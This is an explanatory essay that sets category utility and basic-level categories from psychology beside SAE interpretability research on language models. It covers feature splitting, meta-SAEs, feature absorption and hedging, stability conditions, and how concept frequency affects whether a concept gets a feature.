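P(C) is the share of objects that belong to C, P(f) is the share of all objects that have attribute f, and P(f|C) is the share of C's members that have it. The probabilities are squared because the formula assumes that people guess an attribute as often as it occurs. If a quarter of all objects bark, a person who knows nothing about an object guesses "barks" a quarter of the time. The probability that the person guesses "barks" and is right is then ¼ × ¼, or P(f)². Once the person knows that the object is in C, the probability becomes P(f|C)². The difference is the gain from knowing the category, and P(C) weights it by how often objects belong to C.

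For "dog" in the toy world, the sum works out as follows:

- The two animal attributes rise from a probability of ½ to 1 and contribute 2 × (1 − ¼) = 1.50.
- The five dog attributes rise from ¼ to 1 and contribute 5 × (1 − 1/16) = 4.69.
- The corgi and poodle attributes rise from ⅛ to ½ and contribute 2 × (¼ − 1/64) = 0.47.
- The 23 attributes that no dog has fall to zero and take away 1.53.

The sum is 5.13, and a quarter of the objects are dogs, so the category utility is 1.28. The same calculation for "animal" gives a sum of 2.38 and a weight of ½, and for "corgi" a sum of 5.63 and a weight of ⅛. From animal to dog, the sum more than doubles, which more than offsets the halved weight. From dog to corgi, the weight halves again but the sum rises by only a tenth.

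Attributes no dog has count against the category, even though knowing that a dog has no wheels is also useful. Giving credit for correctly guessing that an attribute is absent would double all three scores and leave their order unchanged, because every object here has the same number of attributes.

### Moving the peak

The peak depends on how many attributes each level has.

| Attributes per superordinate / basic / subordinate category | Animal | Dog | Corgi |
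|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 5 / 1 | 1.19 | **1.28** | 0.70 |
| 3 / 5 / 1 | **1.44** | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 2 / 3 / 1 | **0.94** | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 2 / 5 / 5 | 1.44 | **1.66** | 1.14 |
| 2 / 5 / 39 | 3.56 | 4.84 | **4.86** |

Suppose each superordinate category has a attributes, each basic category has b, and each subordinate category has s. Then "animal" scores higher than "dog" when 4a is greater than 2b + s, and "corgi" scores higher than "dog" only when s is greater than 4a + 6b. Adding one attribute to each superordinate category is enough to move the peak up. To move it down, each subordinate category would need 39 attributes, because each one covers so few objects.

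That makes the experts' results hard to explain. Tanaka and Taylor's experts listed about as many new attributes at the subordinate level as at the basic level, which corresponds to the fourth row, where "dog" is still well ahead. The set of objects being compared may matter more than the number of attributes. If the toy world contained only its four animals, 11 attributes for each subordinate category would be enough, and if it contained only dogs, one would be enough. A birdwatcher spends much of the time telling birds from other birds, and knowing that something is a bird doesn't help with that.

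Experiments confirm that changing the level at which attributes are shared can change the preferred level. Hoffmann and Ziessler (1983) taught three groups different hierarchies of eight simple drawings, with attributes shared at different levels in each. The top level behaved as basic for one group, the middle for another and the bottom for the third. In Corter and Gluck's reanalysis, category utility was highest at the basic level in two hierarchies and tied between the top and middle levels in the one where the top was basic. It was also highest at the middle level in an earlier experiment by Murphy and Smith with invented tools, in which people confirmed middle-level names fastest. People in these experiments had little experience with the words, so word frequency and childhood learning can't be the whole explanation of the basic level.

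The evidence from real categories is weaker. Corter and Gluck used Rosch's attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, and category utility was highest for all nine basic categories. But they first calculated it as if nothing existed outside each superordinate category. If everything is fruit, learning that an item is fruit adds no information, so the superordinate level automatically scored zero. When they added an invented contrasting category with no attributes in common, the basic level scored highest in only five of nine cases. They argue that having no shared attributes overstates how distinctive the superordinate categories are, since other foods are sweet too. When they let the contrasting category share two of fruit's attributes, apple and peach again scored higher than fruit.

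The choice of formula can also change which level scores highest. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on category utility but assumes that people learn the categories that carry the most information about attributes. Corter and Gluck also derived an information score and expected it to rank categories almost exactly as category utility does. In the toy world, though, "animal" scores 5.66 bits and "dog" 5.64, so the information score slightly favours "animal", while category utility favours "dog". With six attributes for each basic category instead of five, both formulas favour "dog".

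Both also treat all attributes as equally important and ignore how strongly people notice them. Corter and Gluck suggest giving each attribute a weight, which would be easy to add to the formula. But the weights would have to come from evidence other than the preferences they are meant to explain.

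## How do features split as the dictionary grows?

Researchers who want finer distinctions from an SAE usually train another one with a larger dictionary on the same activations. This often leads to feature splitting, in which several specific features replace a general one. Many splits don't follow a taxonomy, although splitting looks like a step down one, from dog to corgi and poodle.

### Early examples

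Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting in 2023. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same layer of a small language model and looked for features that fired on base64, a code that writes data as a string of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one such feature, the next had three, and the largest had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The team recognized the third pattern only after noticing that the feature responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

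The letter and digit features led the model to predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature made another digit much less likely. The team thinks this comes from tokenization. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so a token that is a lone digit never has another digit after it. Although this is a real regularity, people would not use it to classify base64 strings.

A feature for mathematical text split in a more familiar way. The smallest dictionary had one feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest dictionary had separate features for machine learning (which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely), for abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup") and for gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian").

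To trace which features came from which, the team calculated the cosine between two features' activations twice, once on the tokens where the first feature fired and once on the tokens where the second fired. They linked the pair if the higher cosine exceeded about 0.4. Restricting the tokens matters because a specific feature doesn't fire on most of its parent's inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an ideal split, in which the children have the parent's decoder direction and divide its inputs among themselves. If there are eleven equal children, as there might be for the "San Francisco" feature that Templeton and colleagues followed through three dictionaries, each child's activations have a cosine with the parent's of only √(1/11), or 0.30, over all inputs, but 1 on the child's own inputs.

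Templeton and colleagues also found features in their larger dictionaries that did not appear to have split from any feature in a smaller one. The dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million features each had a group of features about earthquakes, but none of the nearest features in the 1-million-feature dictionary seemed related.

### Feature families

The third early study, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), trained SAEs on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. The texts were about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. The study compared dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features. All three astrophysics dictionaries had a feature for periodicity, and the larger ones added narrower features, such as one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a type of very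 bright galactic centre), so a general feature can remain after it splits. Other features, including one for a class of hot stars, didn't split. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of dictionary size, though, because the larger SAEs could also have more features active at once (64 in the largest, 16 in the smallest).

The team matched each feature in a larger dictionary to the feature in a smaller one with the closest decoder direction. This gives every feature a parent, even if nothing in the smaller dictionary is close. One supposed family consisted of luminous blue variables (a type of star), Lyman break galaxies, and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models (which describe the universe). The team suspects that these have little in common beyond their similar abbreviations, LBV, LBG and LTB. Tracing descent through the middle dictionary also often gave different children from tracing it directly.

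O'Neill and colleagues also looked for feature families, groups within one dictionary in which a general feature fires alongside several specific ones. They counted how often pairs of features fired on the same abstract and kept a link between two features if one fired on more than a tenth of the other's inputs. They built a tree from the strongest links, leaving out any that would close a loop, and pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. They then removed the parents and repeated the process so families could overlap.

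The families typically had five to seven members. In astrophysics, children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, as we would expect of a general category with distinct subcategories. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that the team counted as clean. The tree shape is not evidence of a taxonomy, because a single pass of the procedure can only produce trees, and it makes the more frequent feature the parent whether or not the other feature is a kind of that parent.

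### Stitching dictionaries together

These early studies leave open how much of a larger dictionary consists of finer versions of old features and how much is new. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out. For GPT-2 Small, they started with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and proceeded as follows:

1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
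2. They inserted each of these features into the smaller SAE on its own and measured whether the reconstruction got better or worse.
3. They called a feature novel if its highest cosine was 0.7 or less, and otherwise a reconstruction feature, meaning that it covers ground the smaller SAE already covers.
4. They added the novel features to the smaller SAE one by one, then removed groups of old features and put the matching reconstruction features in their place.

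Both dictionaries had a feature for the word "with", and the two features had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Inserting a near-copy like this in the second step makes the SAE add the same content twice, which worsens the reconstruction. The larger dictionary's feature for "make sure" had no close match in the smaller one. The nearest feature there, for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Where "make sure" occurred, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

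Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, give the full counts:

| Type of feature in the larger dictionary | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 (43%) |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 (57%) |

Their summary gives different shares, about 35% novel and 65% similar. The shares also depend on the test. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features, 909 (59%) lowered the error when inserted, although most count as similar by the cosine test. Bussmann and Leask describe their cut-off as somewhat arbitrary, and the team had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. When the team compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a match above 0.7, so chance differences between training runs explain little of the novelty.

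The 57% includes features that barely changed, such as the one for "with", and features that resemble several old ones at once, so it is not the share of features that came from splits. In the fourth step, adding the novel features raised L0, and swapping in the reconstruction features lowered it on average. Reconstruction features therefore mainly let the SAE represent the same information with fewer active features.

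Combining features can do this, as an example with colours and shapes shows. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active on every input. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active. If the directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, the small SAE represents a blue square with two activations of 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. The larger SAE needs a single activation of √2, giving a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct the input equally well, so training favours the combined features even though colour and shape are unrelated. "Blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so stitching would only just count it as a version of each.

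### Taking decoder directions apart

If a feature in a large dictionary combines several simpler ones, the simpler ones should be recoverable from its decoder direction. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-features on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. About four meta-features were active for each direction.

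Three members of the team, writing as Bart, Michael and Patrick in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, give the result for a feature that fires on references to Albert Einstein:

Einstein ≈ 0.31 × science + 0.30 × prominent people + 0.25 × space + 0.21 × Germany + 0.20 × electricity and energy + 0.19 × words starting with "E"

Science and prominent people come closest to categories that Einstein belongs to. People associate space, Germany and electricity with him, and the last item is about spelling. The result looks more like the attribute lists Rosch's students wrote than a branch of a taxonomy.

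The same method shows what some splits add. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, one feature fired on the word "talk" and had a single active meta-feature, for speaking. In a dictionary twice that size, it had split into several features. The feature for "talk" as a noun kept the speaking meta-feature and added one for verbs used as nouns. The feature for "talk" at the start of a sentence added a meta-feature for commands, and the feature for phrases like "let's talk about" added a meta-feature for "let's" and "I want to".

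To test whether the meta-features were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick that feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the decoder directions, and its most frequent meta-feature had no clear meaning. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the basic units of the network. They got similar decompositions by listing the nearest features in a dictionary of 3,072 features.

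*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used meta-SAEs to compare SAE designs. In standard BatchTopK SAEs, decoder directions shared more structure as the dictionary grew. At the largest dictionary size, a meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variation in these directions, compared with 42% for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together.

### Four ways to split

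The examples fall into at least four types:

| Type of split | Feature in a smaller dictionary | Features in a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| By kind | periodicity in astronomical data | quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars |
| By token or context | "talk" | "talk" as a noun, "talk" at the start of a sentence |
| By conjunction | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| By position on a continuum | days of the week | single days, and spans of several days |

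Inputs are nested in all of these types, so nesting alone doesn't distinguish them. Every blue square is blue, just as every corgi is a dog, and every "talk" that opens a sentence is a "talk". A taxonomy differs from the other types because its categories follow clusters of attributes. Someone who learns that a dog is a corgi can also guess its size, leg length and ear shape, whereas learning that a blue thing is square reveals only its shape. "Blue square" also belongs equally under "blue" and "square", so it has no single place in a tree.

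Only splits by kind resemble a human taxonomy, and even those are often mixed with another type. For example, the mathematical features that Bricken and colleagues found divide by field, but they fire most strongly on "the" and similar words within each field. Some splits fit none of the four types. San Francisco has districts and landmarks but no kinds, so its eleven features can't be subcategories of it the way corgis are of dogs. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), a feature for "cookies" separated by word meaning into one for food and one for web browsers. A training penalty caused that separation, with no increase in dictionary size.

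Splits along a continuum are the rarest type in the published examples. In a discussion under their post on stitching, Bussmann and Leask described a weekday feature in a dictionary of 768 features that split into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and the other days in a dictionary of 49,152. The old feature's direction was close to the average of the new ones. The larger dictionary also had features that fired on more than one day. This could equally be a split by kind, since single days are kinds of day, but the features for several days suggest that the SAE was also dividing an ordered range in more than one way.

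A commenter there proposed checking how often the new features fire together. If they rarely do, they are alternatives, as subcategories are. If inputs usually activate some mixture of them, they are more like the red, green and blue values that together specify a colour. The commenter also asked how often each pattern occurs. None of the studies described here gives a count, so they don't show whether splits by kind are typical or just the easiest to recognize and report.

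Some splits may not reflect a meaningful distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features. They also report a case in which a single yes-or-no attribute of position was spread over at least ten features that had no clear meaning.

### Does splitting ever stop?

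*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether splitting continues indefinitely, using networks with 64 neurons trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons, but with a penalty at least ten times weaker, it kept growing. The penalty favours combinations like "blue square", but here it also kept the SAE from using spare capacity for spurious distinctions.

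*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues mathematically that splitting can also arise in small dictionaries, and that it depends on how often two properties occur together, whether or not they are correlated. In the example above, colour and shape are independent, but each combination still occurs in a ninth of the inputs if all combinations are equally common.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition under which features remain stable during training. Roughly, when one property is switched off, the others must still be able to take the same range of values. Colour and shape can meet this condition if inputs sometimes lack one or the other, but categories in a taxonomy can't, because an input that has nothing to do with dogs can't be about a corgi. So class inclusion is one of the relationships that make it hard for an SAE to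 keep separate features for general and specific categories.

The most optimistic results come from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of properties, with only a few present in any input. They prove that, under certain conditions and with a suitable L0, a small dictionary should recover the most common properties, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. In the dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% had a match in all five larger sizes.

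This result is compatible with the stitching result because the two percentages measure different things. Leask and colleagues measured what share of a larger dictionary's features are new, while Peng and colleagues measured what share of a smaller dictionary's features persist as the dictionary grows. Even if all 4,096 features of the smaller dictionary persisted, they would make up only 3% of the largest one. A feature can also persist and still split, as the periodicity feature did.

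Peng and colleagues also looked at three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. At every level, from the most general to the most specific, one of the two largest SAE dictionaries recovered the categories best. In some cases, recovery of the parent category got worse as the dictionary grew and then improved again, so a general feature that disappears at one size may return at a larger one.

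## Why does a specific feature silence a general one?

In feature absorption, a "dog" feature does not activate on corgis because a "corgi" feature already includes the dog content. The SAE can then represent a corgi with one active feature instead of two, which lowers its sparsity penalty.

### What the silence saves

Suppose a network has a direction p for dogs and a direction c for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Every corgi is a dog, so c never occurs without p. The network represents a corgi as p + c and any other dog as p. An SAE with two features can code these inputs in two ways:

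| | Faithful SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of "dog" | p | p |
| Decoder direction of "corgi" | c | (p + c)/√2 |
| Activations on a corgi | "dog" 1, "corgi" 1 | "dog" 0, "corgi" √2 |
| Sparsity cost on a corgi | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sparsity cost on another dog | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both SAEs rebuild every input exactly, but whenever a corgi appears, the absorbing one's loss is lower by 0.59 times the penalty strength λ. For this, its "dog" feature needs the encoder row p − c, which gives a score of 1 on other dogs and 1 − 1 = 0 on corgis. The encoder now detects only dogs that are not corgis, but the decoder direction still represents dogs in general, so looking at the decoder direction alone would not reveal the change.

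Absorption gives the same saving as the "blue square" feature but needs no extra features, whereas the SAE needed three to replace colours and shapes with their combinations. The "corgi" feature can always include the dog content because every corgi is a dog.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result in *A is for Absorption*. When the child feature takes over a fraction δ of the parent's content, they show that the sparsity penalty for an input with both properties is 2 − δ, so complete absorption halves it. Their reduction is larger because they don't penalize the growth in length of the child's decoder column. If the columns must have length 1, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.62 at δ = ½ and to 1.41 at δ = 1. In both versions, each small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

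The proof compares SAEs within one family, with fixed activation strengths and directions at right angles. Shi and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would show absorption. They also note that absorption doesn't require superposition, since two directions at right angles are enough to produce it.

Chanin and colleagues got the predicted result when they trained SAEs on artificial data with four properties. One property occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the properties were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare properties occurred only alongside the common one, the common property's feature did not fire on inputs with that rare property, a fifth of the inputs it should have fired on. The other two features were unaffected.

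Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the rare property occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature still activated when both were present, but its activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67, which the team calls partial absorption. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activations but limits how many features can be active. Covering two properties with one feature therefore leaves room for another feature.

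### Words that begin with S

Nobody has a list of the underlying properties of a trained language model, so Chanin and colleagues chose a task with known answers, spelling. The word "short" always begins with S, for example, and Gemma 2 2B is good at naming first letters. They gave the model a few worked examples followed by a new word, and recorded its activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the activations, and looked for SAE features that matched the probe. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

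One SAE, with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the words it fired on that begin with S) and recall (the share of all S words that it fired on), was 0.81 out of 1. In a test prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature usually did, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

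To test whether Gemma used that contribution, the team ablated features, setting each one's activation to zero and measuring how the output changed. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The team then removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, and the effect disappeared. Gemma was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the part of the feature that pointed along "starts with S".

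The team counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs as follows:

1. They found the feature or features that track a letter. Some SAEs have separate features for capital and lowercase L, for example, so they accepted an additional feature if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. They collected the words whose first letter the probe identified but on which all those features were silent.
3. They ablated the active features on those words. A word counted as absorbed if one feature had an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other and its direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's.
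4. They divided the number of absorbed words by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

Average absorption rates reached about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues' reading of the results. They were higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Absorption also appeared in SAEs, including TopK SAEs, that the team trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Sparsity also affected which errors the letter features made. In SAEs with a low L0, they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and in SAEs with a high L0 the reverse was true. F1 scores were best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE did as well as the probe.

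These rates probably underestimate absorption in spelling, because they leave out words on which several features share the parent's content and words on which the parent feature only weakens. The measure also stops working from about layer 18, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt. However, the team set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. We also can't tell from spelling how often a "dog" feature misses corgis.

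Absorption matters for controlling a model through its features. Chanin and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answers by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on the feature for another. This changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others, as we would expect if word features encode the letter for only some words.

### Allowing more active features

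If absorption happens because training discourages active features, parent features should fire with their children more often when that pressure is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found this in their SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. As L0 increased, the probability that a parent feature fired when its child did rose from 0.41 to 0.91, then 0.99. This probability is the coverage score from the nesting test, so the same parent and child could fail that test in a sparse SAE and pass it in a denser one.

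Higher coverage isn't always better, though. Zhang and colleagues describe the three stages as absorption, nesting and polysemanticity. By the last stage, the parent feature fires so widely that it no longer stands for one category. It covers the child because it fires on so many tokens, which is also why the meaningless feature active on a fifth of all tokens seemed to be the parent of almost everything.

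They also found that most absorbing features are not strictly children. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 features and an L0 of 40, the feature closest to "starts with S" missed 682 tokens that begin with S. On 306 of these, a feature for the fragment "st" fired instead, but that feature also fired on "estanding", which begins with E. Of the absorbing features, 99.99% fired on a set of inputs that neither lay inside the parent's set nor contained it, and about half of the tokens they fired on began with a different letter. Many were features for a word or stem together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

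This differs from the derivation, in which the child never occurs without the parent. The difference may arise because a TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features. In these SAEs, the parent feature usually had a positive score on the words it missed, but k other features scored higher. The parent could therefore be inactive on those words without an encoder that specifically excluded them.

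Some parent features miss examples because they are poor detectors of their category, so a silent parent is not always evidence of absorption. The absorption rate correlated strongly with how many of the parent's misses another feature took over (0.95), but only weakly with the total number of misses (0.15).

### When the dictionary is too small

Larger dictionaries absorb more, but smaller ones have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named feature hedging in 2025. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, an SAE with fewer features than the network has properties can lower its reconstruction error by merging properties that tend to occur together into one feature. This effect gets stronger as the dictionary gets smaller.

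Suppose the SAE has room for only one dog feature, and a fifth of dogs are corgis. If the feature's direction is exactly p, it rebuilds other dogs perfectly but leaves out c on every corgi, which gives a squared error of 1 on corgis and an average of 0.20 over all dogs. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees towards c raises the error on other dogs to 0.05 but cuts the error on corgis to 0.55, so the average falls to 0.15. The best single "dog" feature therefore includes a little of c, which it adds even when it rebuilds a poodle.

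Absorption and hedging distort features in opposite directions. In absorption, the specific feature takes on the general one's content because training penalizes activity, while in hedging the general feature takes on some of the specific one's content because training penalizes errors. Reducing the dictionary size to prevent absorption therefore makes hedging more likely. Adjusting L0 doesn't easily solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues cite later work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who found that SAEs also mix correlated properties when L0 is too low and concluded that many commonly used SAEs have this problem.

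Whether a merged feature is a mistake depends on the network. If the network's representation of dogs leans towards corgis, the merged feature describes it correctly. Comparing the feature with a list of human categories can't show whether the network represents dogs this way.

### Why the full hierarchy is unstable

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* helps to explain both problems with a stability condition that nested categories fail to meet. A set of features is stable if no small change to it would lower the loss. The theory applies to an ideal SAE, which has the usual loss but no restriction on how the encoder computes activations.

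The exact condition for two features, "dog" and "corgi", uses a rescaled activation of "corgi", which is its activation minus its average activation, divided by that average. The rescaled activation is −1 whenever "corgi" is off. If "corgi" has an activation of 1 on 5% of inputs and is otherwise off, its rescaled activation is 19 when it is on. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of rescaled activations that "corgi" has on inputs where "dog" is off.

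If the features were independent, "corgi" would sometimes be on while "dog" was off. The range would run from −1 to 19, and any cosine would satisfy the condition. But if "dog" fires on every corgi, "corgi" is always off when "dog" is off. The only value left is −1, so the cosine must be 1. The two features then point in the same direction and are effectively one feature. A general feature and a specific one with different directions can't both be stable if the general one fires on every input that activates the specific one.

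There are two ways to meet this condition. Feature splitting drops "dog" and gives each breed its own feature. This meets the condition easily because the breeds exclude one another, so "corgi" can be on while "poodle" is off. Absorption has the same effect, but it keeps "dog" and turns it off on corgis. The "dog" feature then stands only for dogs that belong to none of the breeds with their own features, so its category sits beside "corgi" instead of containing it. In this sense, absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others".

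The theory also covers an SAE that has a "dog" feature but none for a particular breed. If the breed occurs only with "dog", the optimal "dog" feature must include some of the breed's direction, even when the directions for "dog" and the breed are at right angles. This is why the "dog" feature leans towards corgis in the hedging example.

When an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small was run on text like its training data, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active features broke the condition. The same SAE did produce violations on French text, German text and computer code, so the test can detect them. Many of these violations were hierarchies. On French Wikipedia, for example, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical feature for words like "as" was.

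An exactly nested pair with different directions would have failed this test, so the SAE had no such pairs among the features examined. It could still have had nearly nested pairs, because a single input on which the child fires strongly while the parent is silent can be enough to pass, and a pair with coverage of 0.99 has such inputs. Passing the test also doesn't show that the SAE found the best possible dictionary, since the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

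### A boundary for whole families

The calculations so far assume that the SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly. *HiPACE* examines when an SAE would have a lower loss if it gave up some accuracy and represented a family of categories with a single feature. Each child in the family has the direction v + αr, where v is shared by all the children and r is different for each child, at right angles to v and to every other r. The larger α is, the more the children differ. An input can contain several children at once, as a sentence about apples, bananas and pears does.

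If k children are present and each active feature costs λ, whatever its strength, the two options compare as follows:

| Coding | Active features | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for each child | k | 0 | λk |
| One feature for the family | 1 | α²k | λ + α²k |

The costs are equal at

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Above this boundary, the family feature gives a lower loss than separate features. For example, when α = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and two children are present, λ_c is 0.5, so separate features give the lower loss (0.80 against 0.90). With three children, λ_c falls to 0.375, and the family feature gives the lower loss (1.15 against 1.20). With only one child present, the child's own feature always gives the lower loss, so the boundary doesn't apply to an input that contains a corgi and no other dog.

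*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the result above the boundary, where a general direction displaces the specific features. Chanin and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite case, in which a specific feature silences a general one. The difference matters for claims about sparsity, because a higher penalty on active features favours the specific feature in the corgi example and the family feature in this one.

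The two accounts agree on one point. In *HiPACE*, each child feature already includes the family direction v, so coding by children is complete absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense. An SAE that kept both levels separate would need one feature for v and another for each child's r. It would then have k + 1 active features and a penalty of λ(k + 1), always λ more than coding by children. In this model, a complete hierarchy therefore never has the lowest penalty.

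The boundary predicted the switch well on artificial data. Direct calculations of the loss put the switch within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings, although they used the same loss terms as the formula. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, switched within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from SAEs on a real language model, EleutherAI's small open model Pythia-160m, is harder to interpret. For each WordNet family, the study measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction than they matched the directions of its children. This gap should be larger in families with a lower estimated boundary. In families set aside for the final test, the correlations between boundary and gap were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly chosen siblings did not reproduce them.

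However, the study had originally registered a different measure, which gave a correlation of +0.41 when the prediction was −0.6 or lower. The team traced the problem to family size and developed the new measure afterwards. The estimates also use the number of children in a family, whereas the formula requires the number present in an input. With family size held constant, the estimated boundary depends only on how much the children differ, so the correlations might reflect similarity within families more than any trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

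The study also found that adding family directions to the model's activations raised its scores for the parent category. Adding child directions had the same median effect. This shows that the directions affect the model's scores, but the test doesn't distinguish a general feature from the specific ones below it.

### Corgis and car seats

People also leave some members out of general categories, as when they agree that chairs are furniture but deny that a car seat is. A "dog" feature that misses corgis is similar, but has a different cause. People tend to leave out atypical members, while an SAE leaves out members that have features of their own, because those features can carry the general content too, with fewer active features in total. For example, the "starts with S" feature missed "short", which is as typical as any other word beginning with S.

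The two cases also differ in what happens to the general category. Someone who denies that a car seat is furniture has rejected its membership in the category. Gemma could still use the fact that "short" begins with S, because the "short" feature carried that information. The gap was only in the SAE's description of the model. A closer human parallel might be word choice, since a person who says "corgi" doesn't usually add "dog".

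The two kinds of exception could still overlap. People often recognize a penguin as a penguin before they recognize it as a bird, and an SAE might well have a penguin feature that silences its bird feature. To show that the overlap is more than a coincidence, researchers would have to find that a "bird" feature fails to activate on atypical birds more often than on typical ones, even when the birds are equally common in the training text and equally likely to have features of their own.

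## Does concept frequency decide which categories get a feature?

A penguin feature can stop a bird feature from firing only if the SAE has a penguin feature, which seems to depend largely on how often penguins appear in the training text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Looking for missing features

"Scaling Monosemanticity" first checked whether particular concepts had features. It gave Claude a phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude then labelled each feature, and a person judged whether the label singled out the concept. A feature for mid-century physicists with Feynman as one example did not count, but one for mid-century physicists, especially Feynman, narrowly qualified.

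Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas, but even in the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out what the missing concepts had in common, the team looked at chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They picked 100 to 200 concepts from each family, with single-word names that had few other meanings and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely or never mostly did not. The other families followed the same pattern, and a concept needed roughly the same frequency to have a feature in every family.

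That frequency fell as the dictionaries grew. The number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, predicted it best.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features | Frequency equal to 1 ÷ live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
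| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below the value in the last column. The chance rises gradually with frequency, along an S-shaped curve, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide when frequency is multiplied by the number of live features.

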